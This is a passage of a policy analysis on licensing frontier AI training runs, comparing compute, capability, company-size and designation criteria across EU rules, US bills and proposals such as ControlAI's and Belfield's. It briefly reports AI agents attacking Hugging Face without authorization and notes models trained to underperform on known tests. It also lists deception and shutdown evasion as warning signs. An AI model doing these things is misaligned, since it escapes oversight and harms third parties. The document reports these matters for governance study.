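A developer that distills a stronger model saves compute because that model has already done much of the learning. Hooker and the California report both call this a weakness of compute thresholds, but neither measures how much dangerous ability passes from one model to the other.

Distillation is less of a problem for detecting a new danger than for controlling its spread, because the stronger model being copied has to exist first. If that model's developer needed a permit, the authority would have had a chance to examine the dangerous ability. This is little help if the model came from a country without a permit system. The distilled model may also lack the original's safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring by the company that runs it. A permit rule based on compute could therefore lead the authority to review the first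 model with a dangerous ability but miss later ones distilled from it with less compute.

### Narrow models in biology

Some potentially dangerous models are small because they do only one kind of work. Heim and Koessler distinguish biological tools, such as systems that predict the structure of proteins, from language models trained on a lot of biological data. The biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. The quality of their data matters much more, and there is little research on whether their abilities follow scaling laws.

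The US executive order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. By 2024, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had exceeded the lower threshold about sixfold, and many others were within a factor of ten of it. Hooker saw no clear sign that these models were more dangerous than their predecessors. At the prices Heim and Koessler give, a run of 10²³ operations would cost only about $70,000. A permit rule at that level would cover ordinary university laboratories, which would remove one of the main advantages of compute thresholds.

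The word "primarily" created the opposite error. Galactica, a scientific language model with 120 billion parameters, could work with biological sequences, but they were not its main training data, so the general threshold would probably have applied to it. The case for a compute threshold is therefore weak for biology. A model's training data and capabilities seem to be much better guides to its risk.

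### How many models the thresholds cover

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler counted Inflection-2 as the only model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported training it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Outside researchers had estimated that several others, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, also exceeded that threshold. No developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report*, using estimates from the research organization Epoch AI, found that the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025.

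*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. These totals are cumulative, and the number added each year keeps growing. Bertuzzi's report in April 2026 that tens of models would soon pass the EU threshold fits this pattern. All such figures are uncertain because many developers do not publish their compute, so outsiders have to infer it.

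Falling prices will also let less wealthy developers afford runs above the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing power available for a dollar doubles about every 2.1 years. If that continues, the run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost about $16 million by the end of 2028. A threshold of 10²⁶ would still exclude most small firms, but less reliably.

### Harmless models covered and dangerous models missed

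A compute threshold can cover a model that poses little danger, because the developer may have used its compute inefficiently or for something harmless. For example, Hooker notes that a model needs extra compute for each additional language it handles, so a threshold may penalize developers for supporting more languages. As efficiency and compute both grow, a fixed threshold will also cover more models that are well behind the frontier and whose abilities regulators already understand.

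The EU lets a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the developer is exempt from the additional duties. Under prior approval, the developer would have to make that argument before training, without test results from the model.

A threshold can also miss a dangerous model if its developer was unusually efficient, it learned from a stronger model, or its users run it with a lot of inference compute. Some developers may deliberately stay below the threshold by shifting their effort to improvements the law doesn't count. Hooker cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. Heim and Koessler reply that using less compute makes a model weaker. This is convincing when the developer's methods stay the same, but less so when uncounted work can replace some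 of the training.

Nobody knows how often compute thresholds miss dangerous models or catch harmless ones, because there is no agreed list of dangerous models to check the thresholds against. Benchmark scores are only a partial substitute for such a list, because two models with equal training compute and similar scores can pose very different risks if only one has had safety training.

Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure such as training compute should trigger only light, provisional duties, and that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. Because a ban on training without permission is very strict, their reasoning implies that the threshold for a permit should be well above the one for notification. A higher threshold would delay fewer harmless projects, but it would also let a larger number of dangerous models through without review, and that number would grow every year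 as training methods improved. Compute is therefore easier to defend as a reason for an authority to look at a planned run than as the only test of whether the run needs permission.

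## Capability, company size and official designation as criteria

If compute mainly prompts an authority to review a planned run, another criterion has to determine whether the run needs permission. Legislators and researchers have proposed using the model's capabilities, the company's size, or an official's decision about a particular model or developer. A permit rule can use such a criterion only if someone can apply it before training begins.

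### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes the danger directly. For example, a law might require permission for any model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. But the authority can't test the model until the developer has trained it, and the developer can't train it without permission.

A 2026 U.S. Senate bill and the Sanders–Casar bill's definition of superintelligence both have this problem. The Senate bill defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The phrase "could be modified to exhibit" is useful because a model may fail tests after pre-training that it would pass after some fine-tuning. But the phrase is also very broad, since further training can improve almost any large model.

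One partial answer is to predict the model's abilities from those of smaller models. The developer trains a series of small models with the same design and data, tests them, and extends the trend in their scores to the planned size. EU regulators already accept such forecasts for another purpose. A developer that disputes its model's classification can submit them to the European Commission, along with details such as the training methods and the tools it expects the model to use.

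The accuracy of these predictions depends on the skill. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had closely predicted the model's final training error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also closely predicted the share of certain programming problems that GPT-4 would solve, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. But larger models had been doing worse on a test of whether a model judges a past bet by its odds instead of its outcome, and GPT-4 reversed that trend. Hooker also found that accuracy varies across skills. Forecasts also depend on the developer's methods staying the same, so a new kind of reinforcement learning could make them obsolete.

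Even a fairly good forecast would leave it unclear whether many runs need a permit. Suppose a law requires a permit for any model that will score at least 50% on a hacking test, and that forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A run with a forecast score of 40% has about a 25% chance of reaching the threshold. To keep that chance below 5% for every run without a permit, the authority would have to require permits for all runs with forecast scores above about 25%, and many of those models would turn out to be harmless.

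The other partial answer is to test checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. An authority could let a run begin, require tests each time the compute doubles, and pause the run if the model shows a dangerous ability. The authority would then be measuring abilities instead of forecasting them, but it would no longer be approving runs before they start. A checkpoint may also look weaker than it is because it has had no post-training. If the last test comes halfway through the run, a new ability could still appear in the second half.

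Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that legislators can use such tests to decide what a law covers. They expect properties such as a tendency to deceive people to emerge during training, when capabilities are hardest to establish and sometimes not yet settled. They also point out that a company would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding them brought the company under the law. That would be harmful because the public depends on AI companies for most of what it knows about these dangers.

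A law could answer the second objection by making the tests compulsory or having outsiders run them, but developers could still train a model to do badly on a known test. Keeping the test secret, as with the classified cyber benchmark of Executive Order 14409, makes this harder but gives developers less warning of whether the law will cover them. Capability tests therefore seem more useful for stopping or reviewing a run already under way than for deciding who must apply beforehand. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law might cover any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, if legislators draft it cautiously.

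### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers instead of particular models. Their sample text covers any company or person that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Counting planned spending matters for prior approval because it can bring a company under the law before it has trained anything. The company measures its own spending, and an authority can check the figure against budgets and accounts.

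They argue first that compute is a flawed measure, partly because small reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini can be capable. A rule that covered OpenAI as a company would apply to its small models as well as its large ones, and regulators would not have to decide how to count the compute used for synthetic data or failed runs. The list of leading companies also changes more slowly than their technology, so legislators would have to update the rule less often.

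Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. In another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a very capable agent with no knowledge of secret biological data and a much weaker model with that knowledge. The two could be far more dangerous together than either alone.

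Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A drug company usually can't make a drug riskier after shipping it, so American regulators approve drugs individually. A failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product dangerous, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution. AI models resemble financial products in this respect, because developers keep changing them and connecting them to other software. A rule for companies also avoids disputes over when a modified model counts as a new one.

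*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that auditors should examine a company's security and decision-making as well as its models, partly because even a model that never leaves the company can cause harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many coauthors, so the agreement is not fully independent, but the Hugging Face breach supports the point about unreleased models.

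This is a strong case for supervising companies, but it is less clear how it would work as a permit rule, because a large developer runs many small experiments and could not reasonably wait for permission each time. An authority might instead license the company, approve its security and testing procedures, and let it train freely up to an agreed limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules should be, but list options ranging from public disclosure to the constant inspections and operating licenses of nuclear power plants.

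A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. This is convincing for established companies, but may be less so for a group of investors who fund several new laboratories that share methods.

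The more serious problem is that companies below the threshold could produce dangerous models. At the 2024 price of about $70 million for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, $1 billion would rent enough chips for 14 such runs. Salaries and failed experiments add a lot to the cost, but a company could still train a very large model without spending $1 billion in a year. The California report on frontier AI policy was also skeptical of generic thresholds based on a developer's size, which may have little to do with the risk of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to risky models behind the frontier. They recommend investing heavily in society's defenses if such models spread.

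Anthropic (2026) combines size with compute in the framework it proposed to governments in June. A developer would have to meet two conditions:

- It develops models that require more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The revenue figure covers a company with many customers and modest research costs, while the spending figure covers one investing heavily before it has customers. Unlike Ball and Ramakrishnan's text, the framework does not mention planned spending, so a new company could argue that the rule doesn't cover its first run. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

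The duties in the framework include testing, publication and outside evaluation, but not getting permission to train. Anthropic has since shared a draft federal bill based on the framework with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act likewise has tiers that separate large developers from others.

### Designation under the EU AI Act

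Designation leaves the decision about a particular model or company to an official. Under the EU AI Act, the strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk." A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP meets this test. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

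Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider. A developer would know some of them much earlier than others:

| Criterion in Annex XIII | When the developer can know it |
| --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | Before training, from the design |
| Quality or size of the data set | Before training |
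| Training compute, or its estimated cost, time or energy use | Before training, as a forecast |
| Types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences | Before training |
| Test results, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | As a forecast before training; by measurement afterwards |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | After release |
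| Number of registered end users | After release |

The annex sets no weights or minimum scores for its criteria, so the European Commission makes an overall judgment. The Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. It can also update the criteria without a new law. A developer planning a training run therefore can't calculate whether the Commission will designate its model.

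Designating a model before training would probably be difficult under the current text. The Commission has to conclude that the model has the relevant capabilities or impact, and it considers a model's life to begin when the large pre-training run starts. Criteria based on user numbers can only be met later, once the model is in use. *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT for stricter supervision under a separate EU law on online services only in August 2026, after the service had passed 45 million monthly users in the EU.

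A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission does not accept planned safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. A developer can't argue, for example, that a model capable of serious cyberattacks falls outside the category because a filter will block harmful requests. The developer can cite the filter later, when showing what it is doing to reduce the risk.

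Once the Commission has designated a model, the developer must wait at least six months to request a reassessment. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the request to contain "objective, detailed and new reasons," and if the request fails, the developer must wait another six months. These delays are tolerable when the company can keep training and selling the model. Under prior approval, six months could be longer than the whole training run, so a developer would need a much faster way to challenge a mistaken designation.

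The Commission also expects the EU's standard for "most advanced" capability to change over time as the frontier moves. This helps keep the number of covered models manageable, but it could exclude dangerous models that are behind the frontier.

### Designation by the US Commerce Department

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a US House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would give officials more freedom to choose the criteria. Within 180 days, the Secretary of Commerce would have to consult AI companies and outside experts, then set "capability or other thresholds" for models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and designate those that meet them. The bill gives particular weight to abilities such as evading human control, helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

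Designated developers would have to report dangerous capabilities and incidents within seven days, but they would not need permission to train. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $2 million for each day it continued. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model would also be covered if the Secretary determined that its changes had taken the model over a threshold.

The bill's wording would cause problems in a permit law. Under the bill, the Secretary designates developers as well as models, but a company counts as a covered developer only if it develops, trains or substantially modifies a designated model. A new company planning its first training run may have no such model and so fall outside the definition. The bill also has no procedure for contesting a designation, although a company could probably challenge the regulation in court.

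It does partly address the worry that developers will avoid looking for dangers. Governments generally could not use the reports to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting law itself or respond to a risk to security or public safety. This should make companies more willing to report. A permitting authority could hardly promise the same, because it would need evidence about a company's earlier models to decide on the next application.

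### Three invented cases

Three hypothetical companies each plan a training run. The first spends $5 billion a year on AI research and has already trained much larger models. It plans to train a small general-purpose model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and much of the training will consist of hacking exercises. The second, founded this year, has no revenue and a budget of $300 million. It plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $210 million in chip rental at 2024 prices. The third, a small biotechnology firm, plans to spend about $70,000 on a run of 10²³ FLOP, using genetic sequences from viruses.

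The table gives the likely result if a permit law adopted each criterion.

| Criterion | Rich lab's small model | New firm's very large run | Cheap biology model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute above 10²⁶ FLOP | Not covered | Covered before training | Not covered |
| Predicted capability | Perhaps covered; the lab can extrapolate from earlier models | Uncertain; the firm has no earlier large models | Uncertain; researchers know little about how such models scale |
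| Measured capability | Covered only after a test reveals the danger | Covered only after a test reveals the danger | Covered only after a suitable biological test |
| Past or planned research spending above $1 billion a year | Covered before training | Not covered | Not covered |
| Compute above 10²⁵ FLOP plus high revenue or research spending | Company covered because of its larger models | Not covered | Not covered |
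| EU presumption and Annex XIII | Possible designation, probably after testing | Covered by the 10²⁵ FLOP presumption | Probably not covered |
| Commerce Department designation | Possible, depending on the thresholds | Possible, depending on the thresholds | Possible, depending on the thresholds |

The EU result for the first case could change if the company distilled the small model from a larger one. The Commission's method of counting compute appears to leave out the larger model's training, but *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines as including it. A permit law would have to settle this, since every large lab makes smaller versions of its best models.

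The biology model is the hardest case. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Its guidelines exclude, for example, a model that can only simulate the weather, even one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same reasoning, they would exclude a model that can only analyze viruses, however dangerous it was. Moran's bill is not limited to general-purpose models, so the Commerce Department could cover the biology model under it, but the firm would not know whether it was covered until the department issued its regulations.

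### Combined tests

A law can join criteria with "and," so that a run must meet all of them, or with "or," so that one is enough. Suppose developers plan 100 runs, of which 10 would produce dangerous models. A compute threshold selects 8 of the dangerous runs and 40 of the harmless ones. A second test classifies 90% of runs correctly, and its errors are unrelated to the size of the run.

If a run needs a permit only when both tests select it, the authority reviews about 7 dangerous runs and 4 harmless ones. If either test is enough, it reviews nearly all 10 dangerous runs, but also about 45 harmless ones. Using compute first can therefore save much of the work, but the second test, however accurate, can't catch the 2 dangerous runs that the compute threshold has already excluded.

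The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a US Senate bill in the ETO AGORA collection of AI laws, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were also either general-purpose or designed for outputs related to biology, chemistry, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. It would not have covered a specialized biology model below that threshold, and the one in the example would have needed about a thousand times as much compute to reach it. The bill also required the model to be accessible to users in the United States, which could have excluded a model that a company kept for its own use.

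Anthropic's framework also requires a company to meet both a compute threshold and a size threshold, so it misses the new firm. That may be acceptable for a rule about publishing reports, where sparing small companies matters more. A permit rule would be safer if it covered any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, regardless of the company's size. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention similar alternatives, including a rule that covers all the risky activities of any company that has trained one model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

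The EU's system is a better starting point because developers can challenge the presumption that compute creates, and officials can also designate models below the threshold. A permit law could adapt this by requiring developers to notify the authority of any planned run above 10²⁵ FLOP and submit forecasts and test results from earlier models. The authority would then have a fixed period to decide whether the run needed a full application. It should leave planned safeguards out of this first decision, as the Commission does, and consider them when it decides whether to grant the permit.

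The approval system would still need another criterion to cover the rich lab's small model. A law could require companies above a certain size to notify the authority of smaller runs that focus on specified dangerous skills, such as hacking. For the biology model, the authority could look at the training data, which the developer chooses before the run. A rule for models trained on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses would cover the biotechnology firm without requiring every university laboratory that studies proteins to apply.

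## Proposals to license training

Licensing proposals since 2023 have used most of these criteria, but they differ even more in what they would forbid. A few would make it unlawful to start a large training run without permission, while others would restrict only the release of the finished model.

### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for licensing when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license of a company that broke safety standards. Asked where to draw the line, he said compute would be the easiest measure, but he would prefer one based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He was more tentative in his written testimony, which asked the government to consider licensing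 or registration for the development and release of powerful models. Registration may only require giving notice, so it was unclear whether a company would have to wait for consent.

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who led the subcommittee, published a one-page framework for legislation that September. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. A licensed company would have to manage risks, test its models before deployment, control the quality of its data and report incidents. The framework set no compute threshold and did not specify when in a model's development the company would need the license. A company that already had a license could presumably start new training runs without further approval.

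*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, was more cautious about licensing. It recommended safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, such as licensing. A government might require a license to deploy a frontier model, and possibly to develop one, but only for the riskiest activities and where weaker measures seemed inadequate. The paper gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a simple threshold for models that might be dangerous. Belfield cites it as an early source for tying regulatory scrutiny to compute.

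### ControlAI's three licenses

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has published a more detailed proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It would turn the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's testing body, into an independent regulator run by a bipartisan panel of commissioners. Fees from regulated companies could fund the regulator. It would issue three kinds of license.

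A developer would need a license to train any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. To get one, it would have to present detailed plans for reducing risks, including a procedure for shutting the system down if the risk became unacceptable. The training run itself would be unlawful without a license, which none of the 2023 proposals had clearly specified.

Cloud providers and data centers operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would need a compute license, which would require them to track their chips and verify their customers' identities. About 100 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would reach this threshold, and at 40% utilization they would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Many operators too small to train a frontier model would therefore need a license. However, the low threshold would also make it hard for a developer to hide a run in unlicensed data centers. To complete 10²⁵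 operations in 90 days at the same utilization, the developer would have to divide the work among at least 33 sites just below the threshold.

An application license would cover products built on a licensed model. The applicant would declare its purpose and the sector, such as medicine, in which it would use the model. ControlAI wants to stop a company from developing a dangerous general-purpose model while seeking approval for only one narrow use. Approval would be automatic for applications substantially similar to ones already licensed, as long as they don't significantly increase capability. The regulator would have to decide which increases are significant, and the number of applications could be very large, since thousands of companies may build products on a single popular model.

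ControlAI would also ban some systems regardless of compute, including systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and systems that improve or develop other AI systems. Read literally, the second ban would cover distillation and much synthetic data use, because both involve using one model to train another. In ControlAI's version of the scheme for other countries, the regulator could respond to violations of these bans by withdrawing licenses, deleting AI systems and pursuing criminal charges. Neither version sets a separate penalty for training without a license.

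### From notification to approval of each run

Belfield would introduce approval gradually. At first, companies would only notify the government of planned frontier runs. He put the threshold for these at 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, and it would rise over time. As models became more dangerous, regulators would start to require a risk assessment before each run. This might be a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that operators of nuclear power plants have to make. Independent assessors could comment on it. In the last step, developers would need the regulator's approval for each run and could not proceed unless the regulator was satisfied that the risks were low enough.

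Belfield argues that this would add little work, because companies already plan expensive runs carefully and assess their risks. This argument is convincing for the step from requiring notification to requiring assessment. Requiring approval is a much larger step, because a company that has done all the work may still face a delay or refusal.

He would enforce the scheme partly by preventing companies that refused oversight from accumulating enough chips for a frontier run. Authorities would halt runs that broke the rules, and both the developer and the data center could face sanctions, depending on how much each was to blame. The paper does not specify what would move the government from one step to the next, so a legislature adopting the plan would have to decide whether approval should begin on a fixed date, after an incident or when tests reveal a particular ability.

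### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill that is less demanding than their earlier framework. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy within 90 days. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a guide to the bill, gives its threshold as 10²⁶ operations. A developer would have to take part in the program and hand over its code, training data and model weights if the department asked for them.

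These duties could apply during training, because the bill defines a developer to include anyone who takes steps to start a training run. But the developer would not need permission to start. The bill prohibits deploying an advanced system without complying with the program, and "deploy" means giving access to people outside the company. That would include publishing the weights but not using the model internally, so the prohibition would not have applied to the unreleased OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

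The Senate bill also would not require a developer to pass the tests. The department would report the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them, but a company that had cooperated fully could still release a model that did very badly. If the department was slow to test the model, the company could go ahead as long as it had answered every request. The bill is therefore closer to compulsory testing than to licensing, although an official might delay a release by continuing to ask for more material.

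The fine for refusing to cooperate, or for deploying without having cooperated, would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements and ways to monitor the use of AI chips. The two senators, who had earlier proposed licensing, were now proposing to collect evidence on which Congress could base it.

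The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. As of December 4, 2026, there is no known vote on it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first, which is very unlikely.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 goes much further. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI temporarily, then replace the pause with a system of permissions.

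The pause would apply to "advanced" systems, which the House bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the same figure from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. The EU also uses this threshold for notification. Heim and Koessler argue that stricter duties call for higher thresholds, which would favor a larger number for the pause.

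The head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year, but companies would at least start with a published number. Deciding how to adjust it is harder, because two possible aims lead to thresholds for 2029 that differ by a factor of more than 3,000. If the aim is to keep covering models as capable as a typical 10²⁵ FLOP model of 2026, and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the threshold should fall to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP by 2029. If the aim is to follow the frontier, and the compute used for the largest models grows fivefold a year, it should rise to about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

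According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy an unreleased one. Existing products could stay on the market. Read strictly, the ban on fine-tuning would prevent a developer from retraining a released model to fix a safety problem, so the bill would need an exception for such repairs.

The pause would start immediately and last until the department was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, according to Stan. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to file plans with the department before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Regulators would have full access to a company's systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders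 unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

After the pause, it would be unlawful to train an advanced system without a charter. It is less clear whether each run would need approval. Filing a plan is only notification unless the company has to wait for an answer, and the accounts of the bill mention approval only for release. The department could settle this in its rules. If it required consent to the plans, the United States would require permits for individual runs as well as for companies.

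The permanent ban would apply regardless of a company's permissions. The sponsors narrowed its definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. Their September 3 summary covered systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. By September 23, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains. A system also qualifies if it could destroy or disempower humanity.

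The bill would also ban systems that show warning signs it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics." Roll Call lists the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong report on the bill, adds evading shutdown and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks. Some existing models may already qualify, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without authorization in July. This ban could cover small but dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold, though it has the same timing problem as other capability thresholds.

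Individuals who recklessly violate certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. HK01 reports that a company could lose its charter and assets and have to dissolve, and that employees who do not make the decisions could be banned from the industry for ten years. Because the violation must be reckless, a developer that tested carefully but was surprised to break the capability rules would have a better defense than one that avoided testing.

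Under most permit systems, a slow regulator holds up one application at a time, but under this bill a department that wrote no rules would hold up the whole industry. The president would appoint the department's head, so a president who wanted a permanent pause could cause one by leaving the post empty. A president who wanted the industry to grow would have a reason to staff the department quickly and write lenient rules. "Fully staffed" is also a poor legal test, because large departments nearly always have vacancies.

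Supporters include current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary." Casar acknowledged that some critics oppose a domestic pause without an international agreement.

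The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Commerce Committee, and the House version, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither had become law when The Standard reported on them in November, and there is no known vote on either as of December 4. Both bills will also lapse in January, but Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democrats' agenda on the first day of the new Congress. Democratic control makes a hearing more likely. President Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

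### The proposals compared

The table separates ControlAI's three licenses because they apply to different things. "Not stated" means that the proposal leaves the point open.

| Proposal | Who or what gets the license | Trigger | Stage | Evidence required | If the regulator is silent | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, 2023 | An AI "effort" | Capability, or compute as a substitute | Development and release | Compliance with safety standards | Not stated | Loss of license |
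| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Company | Advanced general-purpose models; high-risk uses | Development; exact point not stated | Risk management, testing and incident reporting | Not stated | Action by the oversight body; private lawsuits |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Deployment, possibly development | Possible dangerous capabilities; 10²⁶ FLOP as an example | Release, possibly training | Risk assessment, outside scrutiny | Not stated | Left to legislators |
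| ControlAI: training | Developer's training of a model | 10²⁵ FLOP | Before training | Plans for reducing risk and for shutdown | No training | Not stated for unlicensed training |
| ControlAI: compute | Cloud provider or data center | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Operation | Chip tracking, customer checks | No operation above the threshold | Not stated for unlicensed operation |
| ControlAI: application | Use of a licensed model | Any product built on the model | Before use | Purpose and sector | Automatic approval if similar to a licensed use; otherwise no use | Not stated for unlicensed use |
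| Belfield, final step | Individual run | 10²⁶ FLOP, rising | Before training | Safety case | No training | Run halted; sanctions according to blame |
| Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Nobody; developers must join a testing program | 10²⁶ operations | Duties from the start of training; prohibition at release | Code, data and weights on request | Release is lawful if the developer has cooperated | At least $1 million a day |
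| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Company, then each release | 10²⁵ operations, adjusted yearly | Before development and before release | Development plans; full access for regulators | Pause continues; later, no charter or release | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of charter; industry bans |

### What follows from the choice of licensee

The earlier example of a new firm with no revenue that plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP shows why the scope of a license matters. Suppose the firm rents its chips from a cloud provider and later sells the model to a larger company.

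If the law licenses companies, a company has to show that it is competent and secure before it has any record of training large models. Once licensed, it can run experiments and start further runs without a new review. The authority can attach conditions to everything the company does, including the internal tests between training and release. But revoking the license would stop all the company's projects at once, and if the company is established, it might also shut down a service that millions of people use. Officials would probably hesitate to do that over a single unsafe run, so the law should also let them suspend just the right to start large runs. A company that buys a model from a licensed company would need its own license.

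A license for each run lets the authority refuse one dangerous project without closing the company. The authority has to review more applications than if it licensed companies, though perhaps not many more. If Belfield's five to ten companies each did one or two frontier runs a year, as he expected, the authority would review 5 to 20 applications a year. At a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the number would be much higher. The license would also expire when the run ended, unless its conditions covered what the company did next with the model. If a developer trained its models continuously, the authority would have to license a fixed period or a fixed amount of compute instead.

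A license for a trained model can be based on test results and stay with the model when the firm sells it, so the buyer would have to meet the same conditions, such as limits on who may use the model. But by the time the model can be tested, the firm has spent most of its budget on the run, and a refusal could bankrupt it. Thieves could also copy the weights while the authority was deciding. Licensing models therefore can't replace permission to train, though it can correct a mistaken forecast made before the run.

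If data centers were licensed, a cloud provider would have to identify its customers and could refuse to serve those without permission to train. This helps to expose unapproved runs, but a provider that does not see what its customers are training can't judge whether a run is safe. A data center license is therefore most useful in support of a license that the developer must hold. Governments can also restrict data center construction. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which went to the Senate Commerce Committee in March, would halt new construction until Congress passes AI safeguards. This is a poor substitute for licensing training, because a developer could still rent chips in an existing data center.

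Another bill, the draft Great American AI Act, would license auditors instead of developers. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed verification organization to check their safety procedures, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. An auditor could lose its license for lacking independence or using obsolete methods. The government would not have to judge every developer itself, but developers would still need no permission to train.

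## What a regulator can judge before the model exists

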